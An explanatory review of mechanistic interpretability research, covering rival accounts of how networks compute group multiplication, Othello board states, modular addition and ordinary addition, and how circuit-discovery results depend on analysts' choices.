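In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) looked at how each neuron uses the matrices of its representation. The standard representation has five evenly spaced vectors, **b**₁ to **b**₅, that the matrices permute. If *x* moves the card in place 2 to place 4, then ρ(*x*) turns **b**₂ into **b**₄. As a list of numbers, **b**₂ has 4/5 in position 2 and −1/5 everywhere else. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for any set of vectors that ρ permutes. The three corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for permutations of three cards.

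They found that the weights of each neuron come from a pair of these vectors, **b**ᵢ and **b**ⱼ, and one further vector **a**:

- left(*x*) = **b**ᵢ · ρ(*x*)**a**
- right(*y*) = −**a** · ρ(*y*)**b**ⱼ
- out(*z*) = −**b**ᵢ · ρ(*z*)**b**ⱼ

The permutations move the vectors around the ρ-set, and the neuron measures how far along the direction **a** they land. The coset team's neuron fits this pattern exactly, with **a** = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), *i* = 1 and *j* = 5. The matrix ρ(*x*) moves the entries of **a** between places like cards, and multiplying by **b**₁ picks out the entry that arrives in place 1. This gives the left column of values in the table, and the formula for right(*y*) gives the right column. The output weight is −4/5 for permutations that move the card in place 5 to place 1, and 1/5 for all others.

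A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair (*i*, *j*), 25 in all, which share the same **a**. To add up their contributions, write *u* for the permutation *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, which moves nothing exactly when *z* = *xy*. Also write a(*k*) for entry *k* of **a**, and *u*(*k*) for the place to which *u* moves the card in place *k*. For this choice of **a**, the sum is

score(*z*) = 8 − Σ ReLU[a(*u*(*k*)) − a(*k*)], with *k* running from 1 to 5.

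For the right answer, every term in the sum is zero and the score is 8. For a wrong answer, *u* moves at least one card to a place with a larger entry of **a**, which lowers the score to 6 or less. The score depends only on *u*, so the circuit is right on all 14,400 input pairs, always by a margin of 2.

Each neuron in this circuit compares two entries of **a** rather than holding an entry of a matrix product, but the total still peaks where a matrix product would peak. The circuit also scores wrong answers differently from the two older accounts. For example, *u* swaps places 1 and 2 for one wrong answer, and places 1 and 5 for another. Both answers agree with *xy* on three cards, so counting shared cosets or taking the trace gives them equal scores, but the circuit gives the first 6 and the second 0. Differences like this may be part of the 15% of variance in the scores that the traces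 did not explain.

Wu and colleagues then proved how the three descriptions of a neuron are related. A neuron's left values are a function *f* of the input permutation *g*. This function can be written as *f*(*g*) = **a** · ρ(*g*)**b**, where **b** belongs to a ρ-set and is unchanged by some permutation besides the identity, exactly when it meets two conditions. It must use a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and it must be constant on the cosets of some nontrivial subgroup, as Stander and colleagues observed. The same holds for the right values.

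Any function of the form **a** · ρ(*g*)**b** is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(*g*), and it has the same value for all permutations that move **b** to the same vector. Conversely, suppose *f* is constant on cosets. Then *f*(*g*) depends only on where *g* sends the subgroup among its cosets, so we can write *f* using the matrices that permute the cosets. These matrices form a representation that splits into irreducible ones. Only one of them can contribute to *f*, and its contribution has the form **a** · ρ(*g*)**b**.

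Neither condition implies the other. If we add 1 to all the left values in the table and subtract 1 from all the right values, the two sides still cancel in the same five cases, so the neuron detects cosets equally well. But the left values are now 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3, which no longer sum to zero, so the neuron mixes in the trivial representation (the one that assigns 1 to every permutation). Trained networks don't show this mixing, and the coset account does not explain why. Conversely, the trace of the standard representation uses only one representation, but it equals 4 only at the identity and so is not constant on cosets.

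The proof covers the left values and the right values separately. New observations showed how these values fit with each other and with the output weights, and how neurons combine into complete sets with a common **a**. These observations are needed to get from a description of the neurons to an algorithm.

### Why networks prefer one four-dimensional representation

Chughtai and colleagues left unexplained why their networks learned the standard representation much more often than standard-sign across 50 training runs, although both have four dimensions and standard-sign performs better for weights of a given size. The size of the smallest ρ-set may explain the difference. This set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons for the first and 10² = 100 for the second.

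Wu and colleagues report that the size of the smallest ρ-set correctly ranks all the representations by how often networks learned them. This fits well at the extremes, where the sign representation needs only two vectors and is among the most common, while the six-dimensional representation needs 20 vectors, or 400 neurons, and never appeared. The ranking is less convincing in the middle. Chughtai and colleagues describe standard-sign and the two five-dimensional representations as about equally common, but complete circuits for these three would take 100, 36 and 144 neurons. A layer of 128 neurons is too small for the 144-neuron circuit, so any network of that size that used the third representation had an incomplete circuit or a different one.

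In a newer study, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained very wide networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. For permutations of four objects, representations with more dimensions were more common. They attribute this to the random starting weights, which typically contain more of the larger representations, and training then amplifies the difference. The argument doesn't explain why a network would learn one four-dimensional representation rather than another, so it can't replace the neuron count, but it suggests that the count matters less when neurons are plentiful. The two sets of experiments also differ in activation function and training method, so width may not fully explain the opposite trends.

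### Compact proofs as a test

Because both earlier teams had supported their explanations with experiments, Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Jason Gross, a co-author, had developed this method with others on a network that finds the largest of four numbers. The method's premise is that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its performance without trying every input.

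The procedure first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then computes the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in that network, and an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. In the circuit above the margin is 2, so the real network must also give the right answer if the error in that answer's score plus the largest error in any other answer's score is less than 2. The share of inputs that pass this check is a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. A false explanation cannot push the bound above the true accuracy, because the procedure always measures how far the idealised network is from the real weights.

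A good explanation also shortens the proof. In an ideal ρ-set network, the margin is the same for every input pair, so the proof needs to check only one. For a group with |*G*| elements and a network with *m* neurons, the time for the whole proof grows as *m*|*G*|², while the time to try every input grows as *m*|*G*|³.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Testing every input showed an accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds on average. The coset account gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network, which is vacuous because accuracy cannot be negative. The ρ-set account gave a mean lower bound of 50.4% in 0.75 seconds, with some networks' bounds close to 100% and others close to 0%.

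The team inspected the failures and found two common problems. In some networks, **a** differed between neurons, so their contributions did not add up to a score that depends only on *u*. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. In others, some of the pairs (*i*, *j*) had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither problem had a mean bound of 91.7%. The other 45 contributed almost nothing to the overall mean.

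The 91.7% figure measures how tight the proof is when the explanation applies. It isn't a success rate for the explanation, because the team excluded networks that departed from it. The 0.75 seconds also leaves out the work of finding the explanation, including several attempts at grouping the vectors for each network. The bounds are still valid, but the time saved measures how much the explanation simplifies the network, not a practical gain. The explanation failed more often on other groups. It did not fit 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects, or 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

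The coset account's 0% is hard to interpret. The account specifies which values must cancel, but not what those values are or how large the output weights should be, so the proof has to use the worst case for everything left unspecified. In the example that Wu and colleagues plot, the ideal coset network had a positive margin, but the possible error was larger than that margin. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been stricter than necessary, since turning an informal account into a proof takes judgement. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous one may only reflect a weak proof. For example, when the team tried to bound the loss instead of the accuracy for the ρ-set account, they got no meaningful result, even for networks that fit their explanation.

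### Interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues had also supported their account with interventions on 128 networks. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the sign of only the left or only the right values, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both, as they expected if only cancellation matters. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a neuron respond to every failure to cancel, cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They thought the matrix account did not predict this last result.

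Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53 (keeping only the remainder after division by 53). A subgroup's size must divide the group's size, and 53 is prime, so this group has only trivial subgroups and the coset account cannot hold. Yet every intervention changed performance in the same direction as before. Reversing one side's signs reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it at 99.7%, and using the absolute value cut the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045.

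The ρ-set circuit explains the absolute value result without relying on cosets as such. ReLU(*s*) is half of *s* plus half of |*s*|. The *s* terms sum to zero across the circuit, so only the |*s*| terms affect the scores. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of a network that already gives the right answers.

This control has a possible weakness. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that neurons in modular addition networks respond to "approximate cosets", which are runs of neighbouring numbers after a suitable reordering. These also exist for prime moduli. If they are right, the two kinds of network may share a looser, coset-like mechanism, which could explain the similar intervention results and would make the modulo-53 networks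 a poor stand-in for a completely different algorithm. Even so, the control shows that the interventions could not establish the exact cosets that Stander and colleagues had claimed.

### What later work could keep

Both earlier descriptions of the neurons held in all 100 networks, including the 45 that the ρ-set account could not explain as a whole. Wu and colleagues could build on both findings because their own description of a neuron's input weights is equivalent to the two combined. Their account also explains the output weights that Stander and colleagues had cited against the matrix account. In the ρ-set circuit, output weights depend on the particular pair of vectors as well as on the representation, so they should match among neurons for the same coset but mostly differ between other neurons.

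He and colleagues have since proved part of this. They show that, for any finite group, training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different), as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. They also prove that the matrices describing the neuron's weights have rank one, and that the matrix for the output weights is proportional to the product of the two input matrices, both of which Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof assumes squaring neurons, training on every input pair and an approximation that holds while the scores are small. It does not establish a finite set of permuted vectors, so the cosets remain an observation about ReLU networks.

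The two teams' explanations of the whole algorithm did not accumulate in this way. "The network multiplies matrices" and "the network detects cosets" were incompatible in the strict sense of Méloux and colleagues, because each team claimed to have found the one algorithm behind the same behaviour. Wu and colleagues kept neither as a complete account. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the dispute to argue for auditing and call the two accounts "partially correct, yet incomparable". "Incomparable" seems too strong, since the equivalence proof directly compares the two accounts' claims about neurons.

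Not all later researchers have adopted the joint account. McCracken and colleagues, writing after Wu and colleagues, still describe the coset paper as refuting the claim that networks generally multiply representation matrices. They present their approximate cosets as generalising that paper's findings, and conjecture that the same idea extends to other groups.

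## How have rival accounts of arithmetic and Othello in networks fared?

Wu and colleagues could derive a joint account of group multiplication because both earlier teams had trained the same kind of network on the same task. Researchers who disagreed about Othello, modular addition and ordinary addition worked with networks and tasks that were less alike, and only some of those disagreements have ended.

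### Othello: black and white, or mine and theirs

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of legal moves such as "D3, C5". The lists did not show the board, yet the model's predicted moves were almost always legal.

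The team tested whether the network kept track of the discs by training probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compare weighted sums of activations, got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got fewer than 2% wrong, so the team concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

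Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) returned to this network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers.

To see why the labels matter so much, suppose the network stores two numbers, *m* and *t*, about an occupied square. *m* is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and *t* is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

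| Player to move | Disc | *t* | *m* | Colour (black = 1, white = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | white | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | black | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | white | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose *m* is 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and *t* is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A linear probe for "mine" only has to read *m*, but a disc's colour is the product *m* × *t*, which no linear probe can compute. Its score, *pm* + *qt* + *r*, would have to be positive for both combinations of *m* and *t* that give a black disc and negative for both that give a white one. Each pair of scores adds up to 2*r*, so *r* would have to be both positive and negative. A probe with a hidden layer can learn the product. A linear probe would also succeed if it saw only Black's turns, since colour and ownership then coincide.

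Both teams therefore measured correctly, and the mistake was to treat a fact about the labels as a fact about the network. Colour is the XOR of ownership and turn, and Zaghw and colleagues used the same kind of recoding to show how a change of variables can spoil a simple explanation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also had causal evidence for their labels. When they shifted the activations along the "mine" direction for one square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

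*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) later described how the network works out the board. Many of its neurons appear to follow local rules, such as marking particular discs as flipped when a certain square has just been played and certain neighbours are occupied. This is consistent with the probe results, which show what the network computes but not how. It would contradict a claim that the network has one general procedure for flipping lines, but a probe cannot support that claim. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, note that heuristics can reliably predict legal moves in a board game, whereas no heuristic is likely to work for every sum in arithmetic.

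### Two ways to add on a circle

A clock adds modulo 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Networks trained to add modulo some number *p* often place the numbers on a circle, with the number *a* at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). The constant *w* is 2π*k*/*p*, where *k* is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. A network usually has several such circles, each with a different *k*.

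Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed what became known as the clock algorithm in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network adds the two angles, using the identities

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

and gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is right. The identities require the network to multiply numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*, which attention can do.

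Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that avoid this multiplication. These networks take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. Its first coordinate is

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*)/2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

and the second is the same with sines in place of the cosines of *wa*, *wb* and *w*(*a* + *b*)/2. The midpoint therefore lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite. The network still has to double that angle, which it can do roughly because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLUs. The resulting score is approximately

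|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30°. To compute 10 + 3, the clock algorithm adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint of the two points, (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). This is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°, and doubling the angle also gives 30°. But the midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, so the right answer gets a score of only 0.26. For 6 + 7, which also equals 1, the distance and the score are both 0.97. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm fails completely when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the answers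 are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

Zhong and colleagues attributed the clock and pizza algorithms to two different networks, both of which added modulo 59. The clock network had ordinary attention, and the pizza network had constant attention that weighted both inputs equally. So the two explanations were not initially incompatible in the strict sense, which requires that both explain the same network. Both algorithms also depend on circular representations, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers that the team trained met its threshold for circularity.

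"The Clock and the Pizza" compares the two formulas on each of three isolated circles in a pizza network. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. A team that had considered only the clock could have reported 75% as a success. But the figure is high because the formulas share most of their structure, so it is weak evidence for the part that is specific to the clock.

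### A common abstraction and a stronger claim

In 2025, McCracken and colleagues proposed that both kinds of network follow a single template, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem says that remainders for divisors with no common factor can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder for a given divisor form a coset, and 10 is the only number in that range that belongs to both cosets.

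For a prime such as 59, approximate cosets replace exact ones, and each neuron responds to a run of neighbours on one of the network's circles. A neuron on one circle might support twenty or thirty candidate answers, but neurons on other circles support different ones, and the right answer gets the most support overall. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for the right answer to lead by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks matched this prediction. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks also favoured the circles that correspond to exact cosets.

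They compare the template to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute the template's features in very different ways. The shared template means the solutions no longer look unrelated, but it can't establish which computation a particular network uses.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the inputs to the first-layer neurons for one circle. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs would form a circle, with all pairs of numbers that have the same sum at one point. In both networks the inputs instead formed a disc, as the pizza's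 midpoints do, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance.

This is better evidence than the abstraction because it comes from the disputed networks themselves, but I don't think it shows that the networks are the same. A few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a term that depends only on the sum, as the clock algorithm requires. The two designs also differ on Zhong and colleagues' measures. One of these tests whether small changes to the two inputs' representations affect a score in the same way, as they should in the pizza algorithm. In 2023 the pizza network scored 99% on this measure and the clock network 33%. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still find a very strong difference between the two designs on this measure, although it doesn't sort every network correctly.

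They also report that networks with ordinary attention vary widely on these measures. Most plausibly, attention moves a network some way from the pure pizza algorithm, and few if any networks reach the pure clock. That would correct the 2023 account of two distinct algorithms but keep its finding that attention changes the computation.

### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models learn to add ordinary numbers mostly from general text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that these models use a version of the clock algorithm. They mainly studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that correctly adds two numbers below 100 80.5% of the time. They found that GPT-J represents each number by its position on a line and on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined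 with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

In their account, attention heads bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position in the text. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. The helix's circles let the model pick out a single number. For instance, if two waves both peak at 95, one repeating every 10 numbers and the other every 100, their sum is 2 at 95 but only 1.81 at 94 and at 85. The sum is also 2 at 195, so the model needs the helix's line to tell 95 from 195.

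To test the account, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with their fitted formulas. At the best layer, the helix for *a* restored 7.21 points of the right answer's logit, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. They then fitted trigonometric formulas to the most important 1% of neurons and removed the others' contributions. The model kept about 75% of its performance with those neurons' real values. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities to turn the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b*, but they could not isolate this step.

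Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that there is no single algorithm to find. They studied all four arithmetic operations, mainly in Llama 3 8B, and found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96. Within its middle and late MLPs, 200 neurons per layer were enough for high faithfulness. Most of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond to a remainder, such as whether the first number is even. No rule gives the answer alone, but each raises the scores of some candidate answers, and the right answer tends to score highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

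Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. The authors attribute the partial effect to gaps in the rules' coverage and to other rules that support the same answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic described a third mechanism, in the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model in which 30 million rarely active features stand in for the MLP neurons, and traced how these features influence one another. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other looks up the last digit of the sum, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that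 ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which matches neither path.

The same "6 plus 9" lookup feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model has to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared. When the team replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

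| Account | Main model | Method | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometry (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J | Replace activations with fitted formulas | Formulas for the top 1% of neurons keep about 75% of the performance obtained with their real values |
| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | Find a circuit, sort its neurons by rule, disable them | Circuit faithfulness of 0.96; rules match 91% of the top neurons |
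| Parallel paths (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trace features in a replacement model, then intervene | No figure for addition |

These figures measure different things. The 75% comes from replacing neurons with formulas, so it tests an interpretation. The 0.96 shows only whether Nikankin and colleagues found the right components, and would be the same if they had misread every neuron. The 91% is a share of neurons, not of behaviour, and a neuron counts as a match if its activity overlaps with a rule by more than 60%. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, but those prompts cover all kinds of tasks.

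### Do the three accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement may come from different descriptions of the same neurons, all of which can be true at once. If a neuron is active when the sum ends in 5, Nikankin and colleagues would say it follows a remainder rule, Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues would place it on the exact path. Similarly, they could describe a neuron that is active for sums between about 80 and 105 as following a range rule, reading the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, or belonging to the approximate path.

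The accounts differ on how the model gets from the two inputs to "ends in 5". A trigonometric identity would handle every pair of final digits in the same way, whereas a lookup table has a separate entry for each pair. Damage should therefore affect them differently. Damaging the entry for 6 and 9 should cause errors in sums like 36 + 59 but not in 37 + 58, though both end in 5. Damaging a rotation should affect all pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step. Lookup features could supply it, but their account would then lose the trigonometry in its title.

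The intervention on Claude supports a lookup, but the method may have influenced the result, because a replacement model that favours rarely active features might divide a smooth rotation into separate entries. The other methods have similar biases. Fitting waves to neurons tends to find waves, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their rules by what people can recognise. The models could also work differently from one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in their other two models, and suggest that the clock may be one of several methods a model combines.

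Most later work has not tried to decide between the accounts. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier studies into algorithmic and heuristic accounts and tries to connect the two with a layer-by-layer description of LLaMA-3-8B. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applied Nikankin and colleagues' categories to three Llama models and found that neurons mostly keep similar roles whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code.

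*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues (2026) that Llama 3.1 8B reuses one compact circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model relies on its mechanism for decimal numbers, not on its separate representations of months and weekdays, as the researchers had expected. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested several versions of the addition task on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. In every pair of versions, the circuit for at least one also worked for the other.

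Reuse of this kind does not by itself favour a general algorithm over a bag of heuristics, because a model can reuse a collection of rules as easily as a rotation. The 2026 study of heuristic neurons found such reuse of rules. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, however, takes the shared circuit as a reason to trust the model on unseen sums. None of these studies compares the trigonometric and heuristic accounts directly on one model.

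The Othello dispute ended when researchers recoded the board, and they had to give up only the conclusion that the network represented it nonlinearly. In modular addition, a common abstraction reconciled the accounts but left out the details that distinguish one network from another. Recoding and abstraction would each help with addition in language models, since remainder rules can be rewritten as waves, and all three accounts fit a template in which the model combines a rough sum with an exact final digit. But neither would settle whether the model uses a lookup or a rotation, which requires a direct test like the one Zhong and colleagues ran on their pizza network. GPT-J would be a natural choice because Kantamneni and Tegmark have studied it, as have Nikankin and colleagues. Researchers could replace the same neurons first with fitted waves and then with rules, and compare how many of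 the model's answers each version reproduces, including its wrong answers to about a fifth of the sums.

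## How much does a circuit depend on the analyst's choices?

The three accounts of addition came from different methods applied mostly to different models, so it is hard to tell whether the accounts differ because of the models or only because of the methods. Researchers can isolate the effect of the method by varying only the analysis of a fixed network and task. Several groups have done this for circuits and found that the circuits change a great deal, but it is harder to establish how much the conclusions change.

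Automated methods usually describe a circuit as a set of edges, where an edge is the connection through which one component's output reaches another. By the usual count, GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. An analyst who wants to pick out the edges behind a behaviour has to settle at least seven things:

| Choice | Typical options |
|---|---|
| Discovery method | Ablate every edge in turn, or estimate the effects from gradients |
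| Ablation | Zero, an average, random noise, or the activation from another input |
| Corrupted input | For the indirect object task, a sentence with unrelated names or with the two names exchanged |
| Metric | Difference in logits, difference in probabilities, or change in the whole output distribution |
| Size threshold | How many edges to keep |
| Prompts | Which sentence templates stand for the task |
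| Sample | Which sentences, and how many |

A specification is one complete set of such choices, and competent researchers rarely settle on the same one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the ablation procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues kept the 2022 indirect object circuit the same and changed only how it was tested. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions in the sentence, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, and it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. With edge ablation at the circuit's own positions, the median was well over 100%, even though this version of the test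 matches the original hypothesis best. Ablating at every position lowered the score, as did replacing activations with those from a single other sentence instead of an average.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the analyst averages across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. On the real circuit, dividing first also gave much higher scores, and a few individual sentences reached tens of thousands of percent.

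In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) trace most of these outliers to division by a number close to zero. The most extreme scores tend to come from sentences on which the full model gives the two answers nearly equal probability, and the absolute gap between circuit and model on those sentences is usually small.

This deals with the outliers but doesn't affect the 2024 paper's main argument, that the ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues illustrated it with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in the network carries only information about position. Setting this edge to zero removes that information and breaks the output, so the edge seems to belong in the circuit. But replacing its activation with one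 from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, so the edge seems unnecessary.

Each result correctly answers a different question, and the analyst has to decide whether working out the position is part of the task. Three automated methods had earlier failed to recover this circuit fully, but all three recovered it perfectly once the search used the same ablation that defined the correct circuit. Some of a circuit's dependence on the ablation is therefore harmless, provided that researchers state which question they asked. This defense does not apply to the order of averaging.

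### How often does the conclusion change?

A faithfulness score can change without changing what a researcher concludes. A preregistered study from August 2026, which publicly fixed its analysis plan before the main experiment, measured the conclusions directly. It was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Circuits are an obvious candidate for such evidence. The study tested whether two analysts using the same model and tool, but different defensible settings, would file the same statement.

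It used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and varied seven analytic choices, taking every option from a published implementation. Combining the options gave 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a claim. A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard statement that included the circuit's size and the layers where the behaviour is located.

The flip rate is the probability that two specifications lead to different claims. Suppose ten specifications split 5, 3 and 2 among three claims. Of the 45 possible pairs, 14 lead to the same claim (10 to the first, 3 to the second and 1 to the third). The other 31 lead to different claims, so the flip rate is 31/45, or about 0.69. The modal share is the share of specifications that lead to the most common claim, here 50%.

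Two further measures compare the circuits rather than the claims. Overlap, also called the Jaccard index, is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of ten edges with four in common have an overlap of 4/16, or 25%. Cohen's kappa measures whether two circuits succeed and fail on the same sentences more often than chance would produce:

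kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 80% of sentences and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means complete agreement. If the two circuits agree on 84% of sentences, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

The study found a flip rate of 73.2% and a modal share of 41.1%. Some of the leading claims placed the behaviour in early layers and others in late layers. The median overlap between circuits was 4%, and kappa was 0.015. No single choice accounted for all the disagreement. Standardising the metric, the most influential choice, still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

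Taken alone, these numbers suggest that circuit discovery is close to worthless. But circuit size inflates them. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a difference in size could by itself make two claims different. Among circuits of equal size the flip rate falls to about 27%. The study also compared the discovered circuits with random ones:

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
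|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Discovered circuits with up to 200 edges agree with each other more than random circuits do, so the methods are detecting something real. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits agree more. Random circuits of that size are spread so evenly through the network that nearly all of them get the same description, while discovered circuits still differ, which suggests that different specifications tend to select different parts of the network. From 5,000 edges upwards, all discovered circuits lead to the same claim, but so do random circuits, so this agreement is not evidence about the task.

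The 27% is therefore an average across equal-sized circuits with up to 2,000 edges, where about 45% of pairs conflict, and larger ones, where none do.

Differences in size also limit overlap. A circuit of 10 edges that lies inside one of 1,000 edges has an overlap of 1% with it. Going by the counts in the table, nearly half of all possible pairs differ so much in size that their overlap could not exceed 4%, however similar their mechanisms. If the median overlap was taken over all pairs, it is weak evidence that the circuits have little in common.

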